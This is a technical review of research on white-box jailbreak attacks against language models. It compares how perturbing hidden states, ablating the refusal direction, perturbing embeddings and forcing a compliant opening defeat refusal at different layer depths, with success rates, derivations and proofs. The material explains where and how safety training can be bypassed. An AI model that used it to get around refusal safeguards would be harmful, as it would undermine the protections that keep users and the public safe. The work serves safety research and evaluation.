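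These rates are far below the 41% that ASA reached on the same Llama model at almost the same depth. Vector length can explain only part of the gap. ASA's vectors are somewhat longer relative to the hidden state than those in the benchmark test, but the 18% came from vectors twice as long as ASA's. The requests also differ, and ASA's figure is the best of 32 layers. Differences between the judges may matter more, since QwQ-32B often disagreed with human labels. Both studies found Llama-3.1-8B vulnerable at roughly similar depths, but their success rates differ by a factor of about nine.

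*The Rogue Scalpel* also tests fixed directions taken from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many features, many of which people can interpret. The directions all come from layer 19 of 32, where the autoencoder's developers trained it, so the results cover only one relative depth (0.59) and can't show how success varies across layers. On the weapon request, these directions produced compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors did under the same conditions. Their average compliance rate across the benchmark was 4.6%, the same as for random vectors at half depth. Of 1,000 features, 817 broke at least one refusal. The most successful feature broke 35 and seemed to represent a harmless concept, verbs expressing possibility.

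The experimenters found that the 30 most harmful of these features had an average cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.027, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the features are hardly more aligned with refusal than random vectors would be. At this depth, at least, a perturbation can break refusal without pushing along the refusal direction.

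### Attacks guided by a probe

In the earliest of these layer comparisons, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied their probe-guided attack to single layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers. Attacking layer 10, 20 or 30 raised the success rate, but attacking layer 0 did not. On safety-trained models, the probe first exceeded 95% accuracy at layer 10 or 11, so the attack started to work at roughly the depth where the probe could tell harmful requests from safe ones. Some relationship of this kind follows from the method, because an inaccurate probe gives the perturbation a poor direction.

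In a finer sweep, few attacks on a single layer had a success rate above 90%, whereas attacking several layers at once reached 100%. Both figures come from keyword matching, which counted garbled text at layer 0 as complete success. Xu and colleagues corrected the layer 0 rate to zero after reading the answers, but they don't report a similar correction for the late layers, so the success at layer 30 is weaker evidence than it appears.

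Xu and colleagues' multi-layer attack works upward through the layers and perturbs a layer only if the probe there still classifies the request as harmful. It perturbed each layer between 13 and 23 more than 60% of the time, and each layer after 24 at most 30% of the time. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure finds the most effective layers, which lie in the same range in their single-layer sweep. But part of the pattern arises because the attack starts with the earlier layers. By the time it reaches layer 25, its earlier changes may already have stopped the probe from classifying the request as harmful, in which case the attack skips that layer.

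Xu and colleagues perturbed layer 10 so that the probe there classified the request as harmless, but the probes' estimates of harmfulness rose again at the following layers. When they perturbed layers 10 through 13, the estimates stayed low. The later layers evidently had another source for the information that the single-layer attack had removed, perhaps unperturbed positions or parts of the hidden state that the probe at layer 10 didn't use. This recovery could make an attack at a single fairly early layer less effective than the probe's output at that layer would suggest.

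Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used a different kind of probe on Gemma-7B-IT, a 28-layer model. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 prompt-based methods and trained probes to predict from the model's hidden states which would succeed. They then perturbed the hidden states so that a probe would predict success. After searching over layers and token positions, they chose to intervene at layer 16, a relative depth of 0.57, at every position and throughout the answer. They kept each perturbation small enough to preserve the model's MMLU score.

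The unperturbed model complied with 17% of the harmful requests. Adding a fixed direction from a linear probe raised this to 26%. Optimizing the perturbation against a small nonlinear probe raised it to 74%, higher than all but one of the 35 prompt-based methods. An automated grader from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, judged the answers. Kirch and colleagues give no success rates for the other layers they tried, so their main contribution to the question of depth is one well-tested middle layer in a model from another family.

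### Diffusion language models

All the models discussed so far generate tokens one after another. Masked diffusion language models start with a blank response and fill it in over a series of steps, and each position can use information from every other, including later ones. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the refusal direction works in three of these models: LLaDA-8B-Instruct, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA-8B-MixCoT.

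Their main sweep shows which layer provides the most useful refusal direction, but it doesn't vary the layers where the attack is applied. For each layer and each of several positions in the chat format, they computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then removed it from the hidden states at all layers, positions and steps. They scored each direction on 32 harmful requests, using a safety classifier called Llama Guard 2.

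In both LLaDA models, the effective directions came from a similar small set of intermediate to late layers and a few token positions. In MMaDA, however, directions from most layers and positions made the answers less safe, probably because the model was already less likely to refuse. With no attack, keyword matching showed that MMaDA refused only 26% of the 100 requests in the final test, and Llama Guard rated just half of its answers safe. Both figures were at least 97% for the LLaDA models.

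The best direction reduced LLaDA-8B-Instruct's refusals from 97% to 0% and the share of its answers rated safe from 99% to 16%. In LLaDA-1.5, refusals fell from 98% to 7% and safe answers from 100% to 19%. The effect on MMaDA was much smaller: refusals fell from 26% to 16% and safe answers from 50% to 31%.

Shnaidman and colleagues also ran a test closer to an ordinary layer sweep, in which they removed the direction from LLaDA-8B-Instruct only within contiguous ranges of layers. Removing it from middle-to-late layers caused most of the loss of safety, while removing it from early layers alone had little effect. Removing it from narrow ranges caused only a fraction of that loss, as in the single-layer attacks on Llama-2. Most of the effect also came from changes at the prompt positions and during the first few steps of filling in the response.

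Diffusion models run the response through every layer at each step, so a change to a late layer in an early step can still influence every layer in the next step through the tokens it helps to choose. This probably makes late layers look more important than they would in a single pass. The direction from LLaDA-8B-Instruct had no measurable effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model of similar size, so there is little reason to expect attack success to follow the same detailed pattern across layers in both kinds of model.

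### Why a fully optimized sweep would matter

The most informative test for a worst-case attacker would search over many steps, at every layer, for the best perturbation of a fixed relative size. None of these studies reports such a test. The gradient version of ASA comes closest, but it takes only one step. Xu and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues optimize, but they target a probe's output, and the size of the perturbation depends on the probe or on how much damage the model tolerates.

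Taking more gradient steps would probably improve attacks on early layers more than attacks on late ones. A single step relies on a linear approximation around the unperturbed hidden state. That approximation should be fairly accurate near the top of the stack, where little computation remains, but an early perturbation passes through many more layers, each of which can make its effect less linear. If more steps do help early attacks more, layer profiles measured with one step understate the vulnerability of early layers, and those measured with random perturbations could understate it even more.

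The choice of direction can also matter more than the choice of layer. At layer 16 of Gemma-7B-IT, switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe raised success by 48 points, far more than the difference between any two neighboring layers in the ASA table. On Falcon3-7B, *The Rogue Scalpel* reports average compliance of 5.7% for random vectors and 63.4% for a single reusable vector derived from successes on one request.

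Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, provide further evidence on how a vector's direction relates to attack success. They studied fixed vectors for traits such as sycophancy or openness in six models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. To find where steering changed behavior most, they tested every layer, but only on harmless prompts, so this sweep gives no attack success rates by depth. When they combined steering at the chosen layers with a simple prompt-based jailbreak, the angle between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on attack success in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

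How far the trait vectors push along the refusal direction accounts for most of the differences in their attack success. This seems to conflict with the results for sparse-autoencoder features, which broke refusals while nearly perpendicular to that direction, though much less often, in about one case in 20. The two results are compatible if there are several ways to break a refusal. A layer could be sensitive to one kind of push and robust to another, so a layer profile measured with random vectors may not carry over to a fixed direction.

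### What recurs and what varies between models

Middle layers are vulnerable in every safety-trained model that these studies examined closely. Random vectors work best at relative depths of about 0.3 to 0.55. Probe-guided attacks work well between about 0.4 and 0.7 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and at 0.57 in Gemma-7B-IT. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the sensitive range extends from the middle toward the late layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the only model with a peak reported by two independent studies, at layers 16 and 17.

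Some of this consistency comes from which layers the studies chose to test. *The Rogue Scalpel* planned its comparison around the middle third of the layers, and Kirch and colleagues trained their probes at a middle layer before they searched for the best place to intervene. Only Gu and colleagues tested every layer of several models with perturbations of equal relative size, so the evidence that attacks work less well at early and late layers depends heavily on their experiments with random vectors.

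Results are less consistent for the earliest and latest layers. Attacks on the very first layers did poorly in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where they ruined the generated text, and in LLaDA-8B-Instruct. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was weakest only a third of the way up, where attacks succeeded 60% of the time. In late layers, the results depend on the attack method. Random vectors lost much of their effect on Llama-3.1-8B by two-thirds of the way up, whereas attacks against a probe still raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 30 of 32, at least when measured by keyword matching.

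Models also differ in how concentrated the vulnerability is in particular layers. Attack success has a fairly distinct peak in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a plateau in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while MMaDA is sensitive to directions from almost any layer. Protecting only the peak layer would therefore help somewhat on Qwen but very little on Llama, where an attacker could move one layer up or down and succeed just as often.

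## Why early-layer attacks behave like attacks on the input embeddings

Before the first layer, a token's hidden state is its embedding, so adding a perturbation there is an embedding attack. The model receives continuous input vectors that need not match any token in its vocabulary. After one layer, a hidden-state attack is no longer identical to an embedding attack, but the two should still be similar because a single layer usually changes the residual stream by a limited amount. How similar they remain at later layers depends on how the layers in between transform a perturbation.

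### Reproducing a hidden-state attack from the embeddings

Stack the embeddings at all token positions into one long vector $e$, and let $F_l(e)$ be the hidden states after layer $l$, stacked in the same way. If an attacker changes the embeddings by a small amount $u$, then

$$F_l(e+u) \approx F_l(e) + Ju$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each number in the hidden states changes with each number in the embeddings. $J$ is square, because a hidden state has as many entries as an embedding. If it is also invertible, the attacker can choose

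$$u = J^{-1}d$$

and get, to first order, the same hidden states as from injecting $d$ after layer $l$. The layers above then receive the same input in both cases and produce the same logits.

In a model with two-entry hidden states, suppose that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.3\\0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Injecting $(1.3, 0.9)$ after layer $l$ has the same effect as adding $(1, 1)$ to the embedding. The injected vector has a length of 1.58 and the embedding change 1.41, so a change of similar size at the embedding can match the injection. Early layers might behave this way, since each one adds to the residual stream without replacing it. This keeps $J$ near the identity matrix as long as the additions respond weakly to small changes.

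Now suppose $J$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. To produce $(0, 0.9)$ at layer $l$, the attacker must add $(0, 90)$ to the embedding, a vector 100 times as long. The linear approximation is unlikely to hold that far, so the formula may give the wrong answer. In general, the matching embedding change can be up to $1/\sigma_{\min}$ times as long as $d$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which $J$ scales the length of any vector.

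Converting an embedding attack into a hidden-state attack is easier than the reverse. An attacker can exactly reproduce the effect of an embedding change $u$ on the hidden states after layer $l$ by adding $d = F_l(e+u) - F_l(e)$ to those states, without inverting or approximating $F_l$. Within a single pass through the model, an attacker who can perturb every position freely can therefore achieve at layer $l$ anything they could achieve at the embeddings. The question is how much larger a perturbation must be to have the same effect when the attacker moves from layer $l$ back to the embeddings.

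### Why the match gets worse with depth

$J$ is a product of one matrix per layer, so small distortions can compound. Suppose each layer scales one direction by 1.1 and another by 0.9. If these directions line up from layer to layer, the ratio between the most and least stretched directions is $(1.1/0.9)^l$, which is 1.8 after three layers, 25 after 16 and about 600 after 32. Real layers won't line up this neatly, so these figures are a worst case for the assumed factors. Jing and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B amplified small early perturbations, which is evidence of stretching. However, the size of the embedding perturbation needed to match a hidden-state perturbation depends on the directions that shrink, which they didn't measure.

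The first-order approximation also gets worse with depth. $J$ describes the model at the original embeddings, but attention weights and MLP outputs change as the input moves away from them, and errors carry over from each layer to the next. The problem is more serious because hidden states grow with depth. Suppose the hidden state after layer 4 is ten times as long as the embedding. An injected vector with a relative size of 0.1 is then as long as the embedding. Even if $J$ were the identity, the matching embedding change would have a relative size of 1. If that change were perpendicular to the embedding, it would turn the first layer's input by 45 degrees. The first layer would probably respond quite differently, and the match would fail.

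Attention also makes it harder to reproduce an injected vector by changing the input embeddings. A vector injected at layer $l$ can alter a single position there, but attention spreads a change in one token's embedding to later positions before it reaches that layer. The attacker therefore has to adjust the later tokens' embeddings as well, to cancel these effects.

An attack on the input embeddings can match a hidden-state injection for a fixed prompt, but the two can diverge once the model starts generating. Each response token attends to the prompt positions at every layer. An embedding attack changes the information at those positions from the first layer on, while an injection after layer $l$ changes it only in the layers above $l$. The two attacks can therefore agree on the first response token and disagree on the tenth, unless the attacker also perturbs the response tokens' embeddings.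 In a 32-layer model, this information differs in only two layers if the injection is after layer 2, but in 25 of the 32 if it is after layer 25.

### An exact match exists, at a price

A match within a single pass is still possible despite these difficulties. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that in standard transformers, every possible set of hidden states comes from some set of continuous input vectors. The proof uses the normalization before each attention or MLP step. Each step turns $x$ into $x + b(x)$. Since $b(x)$ is computed from a normalized copy of $x$, its length never exceeds a fixed number $M$.

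To reach a target $y$, the attacker needs an $x$ with

$$x = y - b(x)$$

The right-hand side is continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it has at least one fixed point. That point is the required input, and it lies within $M$ of $y$. Repeating the argument step by step down the stack gives a set of embeddings that produces the target hidden states exactly.

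Jiang and Haghtalab also ran a version of this search on GPT-2. They chose 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which the model couldn't have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. They worked through each text one position at a time, adjusting the input vector by gradient descent until the last layer's output decoded to the right word. The search succeeded for all 45 texts.

The theorem holds for the last layer as much as for the second, so the existence of a match can't set early-layer attacks apart. The difference is in how far the input embeddings must move to produce the match. The theorem puts no useful limit on that distance, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that reaching some outputs may take very large or atypical inputs, as in the diagonal example. The result also covers only a single pass. For a simplified model that feeds each output vector directly back in as the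 next input, they prove that some pairs of successive outputs are unreachable.

### The refusal computation still lies ahead

An early-layer attack also resembles an embedding attack because much of the model has yet to run in both cases. Xu and colleagues' probes could reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones only from layer 10 or 11 onward. A perturbation at layer 2 therefore changes the input to the layers that work out whether a request is harmful, but leaves those layers intact.

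Later layers can turn a well-chosen early shift into fluent text, but they can also undo part of the shift. The attacker has to hide what makes the request objectionable without hiding what it asks for, or the model may answer a different question. A random vector is poorly suited to this because it disturbs both. An optimized vector can in principle hide only the first, which is one reason to expect a larger gap between random and optimized attacks at early layers than at late ones.

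### Forcing exact text from the embeddings

The best-known demonstration of how much an attacker can control from the embeddings is a 2023 experiment by Fort. It used a random string of tokens as context and another random string as the target. Fort optimized a perturbation to the vectors of the first $a$ context tokens, right after the embedding layer, and counted the attack as a success only if the model's top choices reproduced the target token for token. The longest target that worked in half of the attempts, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of perturbed tokens:

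$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

In Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048-entry hidden states, the constant $\kappa$ was between 119 and 128, depending on which experiments were included in the fit. Perturbing one token's vector could therefore control more than 100 output tokens. When Fort perturbed only a fraction $f$ of the entries, or used one perturbation for $n$ contexts at once, the limit became $\kappa f a/n$. By this formula, perturbing half of one vector's entries across two contexts could control about 32 tokens in each.

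Across five Pythia models, Fort needed between about 15 and 24 entries of the perturbed vector per forced token, which supports the idea that control depends mainly on how many numbers the attacker can set. But Phi-1, a Microsoft model with the same width as Pythia-1.4B, required 48, so width isn't the only factor. Attention evidently carries an embedding change across long stretches of text. In the smallest Pythia model, 100 tokens of unrelated text between the perturbed token and the target made no visible difference, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one perturbed vector still fixed about eight output tokens.

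Fort's experiments were not jailbreaks. The Pythia models had no refusal training to overcome, and Fort did not limit the size of the perturbation. Forcing a model to output a string the attacker already has also gives the attacker no new information. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that practical attacks often force only a compliant opening and rely on the model to supply the rest. If so, a jailbreak may need to force far fewer tokens than Fort did, but the model must still be capable enough to complete the response.

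Fort perturbed the embeddings in all of the detailed experiments. In exploratory runs that perturbed later layers, the attack worked "equally well", according to the paper's conclusion, which gives no figures. This is roughly what one would expect without a size limit, since an attacker can make the perturbation as large as needed. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks of equal relative size.

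### Embedding attacks on safety-trained models

More recent work tests embedding attacks on models that do refuse harmful requests, with mixed results. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) reports success rates of up to 96.43% across several safety-trained models. The attack perturbs the embeddings of the most suspicious words in a request, using a gradient-free search to find a suitable perturbation size. Words with a strong harmful meaning were particularly vulnerable.

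*Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Models consistently refused when certain measurable features of the embeddings exceeded a threshold. The paper's attack weakens those features so that the model is less likely to detect that the request is harmful. Both findings fit the idea that an attack at such an early stage works by changing the input to the refusal computation.

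*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that an embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses. It scored answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were. The embedding attack left the weights unchanged, while the other eight retrained the model. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful examples gave an average score of 0.82, and every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

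The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The 96.43% is a best case, and an answer can count as a successful attack while being too vague to score well on specificity. A search over embeddings can also miss the best perturbation. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an embedding attack and an attack on layer 0 both tended to produce broken text, which is consistent with the two kinds of attack failing in similar ways, though the methods and models differed.

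A proper test of whether early-layer attacks resemble embedding attacks would optimize perturbations of equal relative size at the embeddings and after each of the first few layers, using the same safety-trained model and the same requests. None of these studies does this, so the claim is based mainly on the derivation, which is exact before the first layer and probably a good approximation for a few layers after it.

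*Depth Charge* (2026) claims more broadly that jailbreaks tend to become more effective as they move from the prompt to the embeddings and further into the model, because safety training reaches only a limited depth. Its category of embedding-level attacks includes steering vectors that act on hidden states, so it doesn't separate embeddings from early layers. The trend also doesn't continue through the last layers for every kind of attack. In the layer sweeps on Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors worked best around the middle layers and less well in later ones.

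### Why a perturbed state almost never has a matching prompt

An embedding attack is still very different from a prompt, which can use only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary. The difference persists in later layers. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that after an attacker adds a vector to the hidden states, almost surely no text prompt alone could have produced the same states.

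Intuitively, adding a random perturbation to a hidden state should give a state that no prompt produces. The vocabulary and the context window are finite, so there are finitely many prompts and they produce finitely many hidden states. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, and together they take up no volume. For example, if prompts could only produce the states 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on along a line, adding a random real number to one of them would have zero probability of landing exactly on another.

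This isn't yet a proof for the refusal direction, which an experimenter computes from the model's own hidden states and which might, for all the counting argument shows, point from one natural state to another. Mishra and colleagues deal with this by treating the weights $\Theta$ as the random quantity. For a steered state $\tilde r$ and the natural state $r'$ of a candidate prompt, they define

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'(\Theta) - \tilde r(\Theta)\rVert^2$$

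which is zero only if the two states match. With common smooth activation functions in the MLPs, $g$ is analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its Taylor series. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is therefore enough to find a single choice of weights for which $g$ is positive, and Mishra and colleagues construct one by hand. Randomly initialized weights then give a match with probability zero, and since there are only countably many prompts, the probability remains zero when all of them are candidates. An earlier result that ordinary training preserves this kind of separation extends the conclusion to trained models.

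The proof covers random vectors and differences between average hidden states, under mild conditions on the prompts being averaged. An adversary could still force a match at one position by using the difference between two natural states as the vector, but the states almost surely differ again at the next position.

The theorem is about exact equality, but an attacker only needs a prompt whose hidden states are close enough to the steered ones, which would usually produce the same words. The theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt, and neither does a counting argument. The hidden states of gpt-oss-120b have 2,880 dimensions, and at least $10^{2880}$ prompts are needed to put one within a tenth of the radius of every point in a ball with that many dimensions. With that model's vocabulary, that many prompts exist once they reach about 540 tokens, far less than a modern context window. Experiments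 would have to show whether their hidden states are spread widely enough. The proof also assumes real-valued arithmetic, whereas hardware rounds every number.

### Searching for the missing prompts

Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts in three chat models with roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer, one each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They used two fixed directions, the refusal direction and a vector for an "evil" persona, with ten requests for each. Their main tool, the SipIt algorithm, recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every vocabulary token at the first position, keeping the one that matches, and moving on to the next.

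SipIt recovered the original prompt from natural hidden states in every model, but on steered states it failed at the first token every time. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so trying the whole vocabulary there covers every possible prompt. The failure therefore rules out any prompt whose states match the steered ones from the start, but not a longer prompt whose states match only toward the end.

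When Mishra and colleagues forced the algorithm to accept the nearest token at each position, it mostly reconstructed the original request, and the model responded as usual. The steered states were therefore closer to the original request than to the alternatives in the search. The results were similar for a Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight, so rounding doesn't seem to create matches easily.

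They then tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. In the Llama model, 32 or 64 examples were often enough to overcome refusal. If the examples worked in the same way as steering, the hidden states should have moved toward the steered ones, but they moved further away. The distance didn't shrink in the other two models either. In a smaller, more direct test, the Llama model was asked to copy out a steered answer shown in the prompt. It reproduced the answer word for word, but its hidden states differed from the steered ones.

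So prompts can lead to similar behavior without producing the same internal states. Mishra and colleagues also tried a much simpler attack, which forces the response to begin with a cooperative word and lets the model continue. The attacker must control the first response token, which some interfaces allow, but doesn't need access to activations. The table compares this attack with steering along the refusal direction on 572 harmful requests.

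| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained against hidden-state perturbations | 0% | 0% | 91% |

These rates come from keyword matching, and the 40% and 48% rates without any attack suggest that this method overcounts compliance here. Overcounting does not easily explain the contrast in the last row, where the model trained against hidden-state perturbations never complied after a forced opening but complied with 91% of requests under steering. Resistance to one simple text-based attack therefore did not reliably predict how the model would behave when someone could edit its activations.

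## Why late-layer attacks approach direct control of the output

A perturbation added after the last layer passes only through the final normalization and the unembedding, so its effect on the logits depends only on how these two steps transform the hidden state.

### Reversing a choice between two tokens

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out this last step for the Llama and Qwen families. These models use RMS normalization, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. With $W$ for the unembedding matrix, $g$ for the gains and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the logits are

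$$z = \frac{W(g\odot h)}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

Each token has its own row in $W$. Let $w_a$ be the row for a word that opens a compliant answer and $w_b$ the row for a word that opens a refusal, and let $u = g\odot(w_a-w_b)$. The compliant word's lead over the refusal is then

$$z_a - z_b = \frac{u\cdot h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the winner depends only on the sign of $u\cdot h$. To change the winner, an attacker has to push $h$ across the plane where $u\cdot h = 0$. The shortest push to that plane is parallel to $u$ and has length $|u\cdot h|/\lVert u\rVert$.

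For example, take $u = (3,4)$ and $h = (-2,-1)$. Then $u\cdot h = -10$, so the refusal word scores higher. Since $u$ has length 5, the distance from $h$ to the plane is $10/5 = 2$. Adding $d = (1.2, 1.6)$ to $h$ gives $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and $u\cdot(h+d) = -2.4+2.4 = 0$, so the two words tie. Any longer push in the same direction makes the compliant word score higher.

Dividing that distance by the length of $h$ gives the relative perturbation size the attacker needs. This ratio equals the absolute cosine of the angle between $u$ and $h$, so it can't exceed 1. It is 0.89 in the example, but vectors with thousands of entries are often close to perpendicular, which puts the cosine near 0. If the cosine were 0.1, a perturbation a tenth as long as the hidden state would be enough.

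A random vector typically has to be roughly 64 times as long as the best one to have the same effect on this choice, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions only about 1/64 of its length lies along $u$. This probably contributes to the weak results for random vectors in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A random vector also shifts all the other logits, and an unrelated token may end up with the highest one, which might explain why attack success on the base Qwen model peaked at the last layer.

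### What the attacker can't set

To become the top choice, the compliant word needs a higher logit than every other token. That may be impossible for some tokens. If a token's row in $W$ is an average of other rows, its logit is the same average of their logits and can never exceed all of them.

The attacker also can't set the logits independently. In gpt-oss-120b, a hidden state has 2,880 entries, so the attacker's possible changes to the 201,088 logits lie in a space of at most 2,880 dimensions. This limit hardly matters for a jailbreak, since a few well-chosen tokens may be enough to start a compliant answer.

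Normalization also limits one token's lead over another. Before the model applies the gains, the normalized vector always has length $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is its number of entries, so the lead can't exceed $\sqrt n\,\lVert u\rVert$, however large the perturbation is.

### How little the last few layers change

The derivation is exact only after the last layer. At earlier layers, it is a good approximation as long as the later layers respond only weakly to the perturbation.

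There is decent evidence that late layers change their input relatively little. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured the angles between hidden states at different depths in seven models and found that neighboring deep layers were usually very similar. They could remove up to about half the layers of Llama-2-70B, mainly deep ones, before its accuracy on question-answering tests collapsed. For Qwen models, the limit was only about 20%, and removing any layers worsened performance on mathematical reasoning. The final layer, however, changed the hidden state's direction so much that Gromov and colleagues recommend never removing it.

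A layer that adds little could still react strongly to an altered input. Csordás and colleagues tested this more directly on Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, although the second-half layers mattered just as much for the model's prediction. The second-half layers seem to refine the next-token probabilities largely independently of one another. However, contributions grew again in the last few layers. The experiment used only ten math problems. Skipping one late layer is also a fairly small disturbance, so late layers might still react strongly to a perturbation as large as the hidden state itself.

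The final layer also stands out in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a fixed vector for one layer at a time to improve a model's answers to math problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, any two vectors injected below the last layer produced average shifts in the final hidden state with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's shift had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

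Sinii and colleagues tested how the final layer processes a vector injected just before it by letting the vector bypass parts of that layer. Bypassing attention preserved more than half of the accuracy gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bypassing the whole layer reduced the gain to roughly what the last-layer vector achieved. The final MLP's processing of the vector therefore contributes to the gain, so an attack one layer from the top does more than edit the logits directly.

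The depth at which an attacker can write directly to the output seems to depend on where the model's answer becomes readable in the hidden states. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the unembedding matrix to the hidden states at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers in five kinds of simple completion task. The correct answer was never the top token in layers 0 to 15, and it emerged sharply between layers 18 and 24. Adding a fixed direction toward a chosen answer also worked only in late layers. The direction's projection through the unembedding matrix predicted its effect fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.84 in three models.

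Billa's tasks had one-word answers, so the results don't show the depth at which the same thing starts to happen for refusal. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes that models use late layers to predict content words, recall facts and reason, while early layers handle easier predictions such as function words. A late perturbation can therefore disrupt the model's work on the content of the answer an attacker wants.

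### How far a late change to the prompt reaches

An attack that changes only the prompt positions' hidden states after the last layer can directly influence only the first response token. If the attack changes them one layer earlier, the last layer can still attend to those positions, so the perturbation also reaches later tokens through a single attention step.

In practice, attention in the late layers may carry little information from earlier positions. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the hidden states of every token except the current one in four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. In one test, they asked for the capital of a country and replaced the hidden states of the country's name with those of another country. When they made the swap in the lower two-thirds of the layers, the models output the second country's capital, but when they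 made it in the top third, the models still output the first country's capital.

They also replaced the earlier tokens' states with random vectors of the same length. On the questions about capitals, this did no harm in roughly the top 30% of layers. On arithmetic it was harmless only in the top 10%, and on a reading-comprehension test two of the three models never fully recovered their normal accuracy. So the depth at which earlier tokens' states stop mattering depends on the model and the task. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping layers in the second half of the model for earlier tokens barely affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

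None of these experiments tested refusal. But if refusal behaves like the factual questions, an attack on late hidden states only at the prompt positions would have little influence beyond the first response token. To keep control of the answer, the attacker would have to perturb the response positions as well.

### What the first token can decide

Controlling one token may still be enough, because refusal often depends heavily on how the response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of cases, and a safety-trained Gemma model opened with a single phrase in 96.7%.

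Qi and colleagues found that base models, which have no refusal training, gave far fewer harmful answers when the researchers started their responses with a short refusal phrase. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the Llama-2-7B base model's answers harmful without a refusal phrase, and between 2.1% and 16.4% with one, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma-7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

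Conversely, when they started the responses of safety-trained models with part of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to more than 50% as the supplied text grew longer. They also found that the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models differed far more at the first few tokens of harmful answers than at later ones.

A proposed explanation is that training rarely includes responses that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. People don't naturally write such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little training on what to do after one.

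A one-time perturbation after the last layer can do no more than change the first token, so its success rate can't exceed that of picking the best first token for each request. Judging by Mishra and colleagues' test of a forced cooperative opening, a one-token attack at the last layer would probably work well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and badly on the version trained against hidden-state perturbations, though nobody in these studies tried it.

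Controlling one token won't always be enough to prevent a refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the first refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of the output, so a model can begin neutrally and refuse a sentence later. Reasoning models add a further complication because their first token begins a chain of thought rather than an answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked how strongly the hidden states of such models pointed along a refusal direction. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this signal dropped noticeably around the first generated token even on harmless requests, so a drop there doesn't by itself show that the model is about to comply with a harmful one.

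### The same push at every step

An attacker who wants more than one token might add the same vector after the last layer at every step. The resulting logits are

$$z' = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(h)}{\mathrm{rms}(h+d)}\,z \;+\; \frac{W(g\odot d)}{\mathrm{rms}(h+d)}$$

The first term is the original logits multiplied by a factor, which is about 0.71 if $d$ is perpendicular to $h$ and equally long. The second term is a bias toward certain tokens. Its size varies a little with $h$, but it favors the same tokens in the same order whatever the model has written so far.

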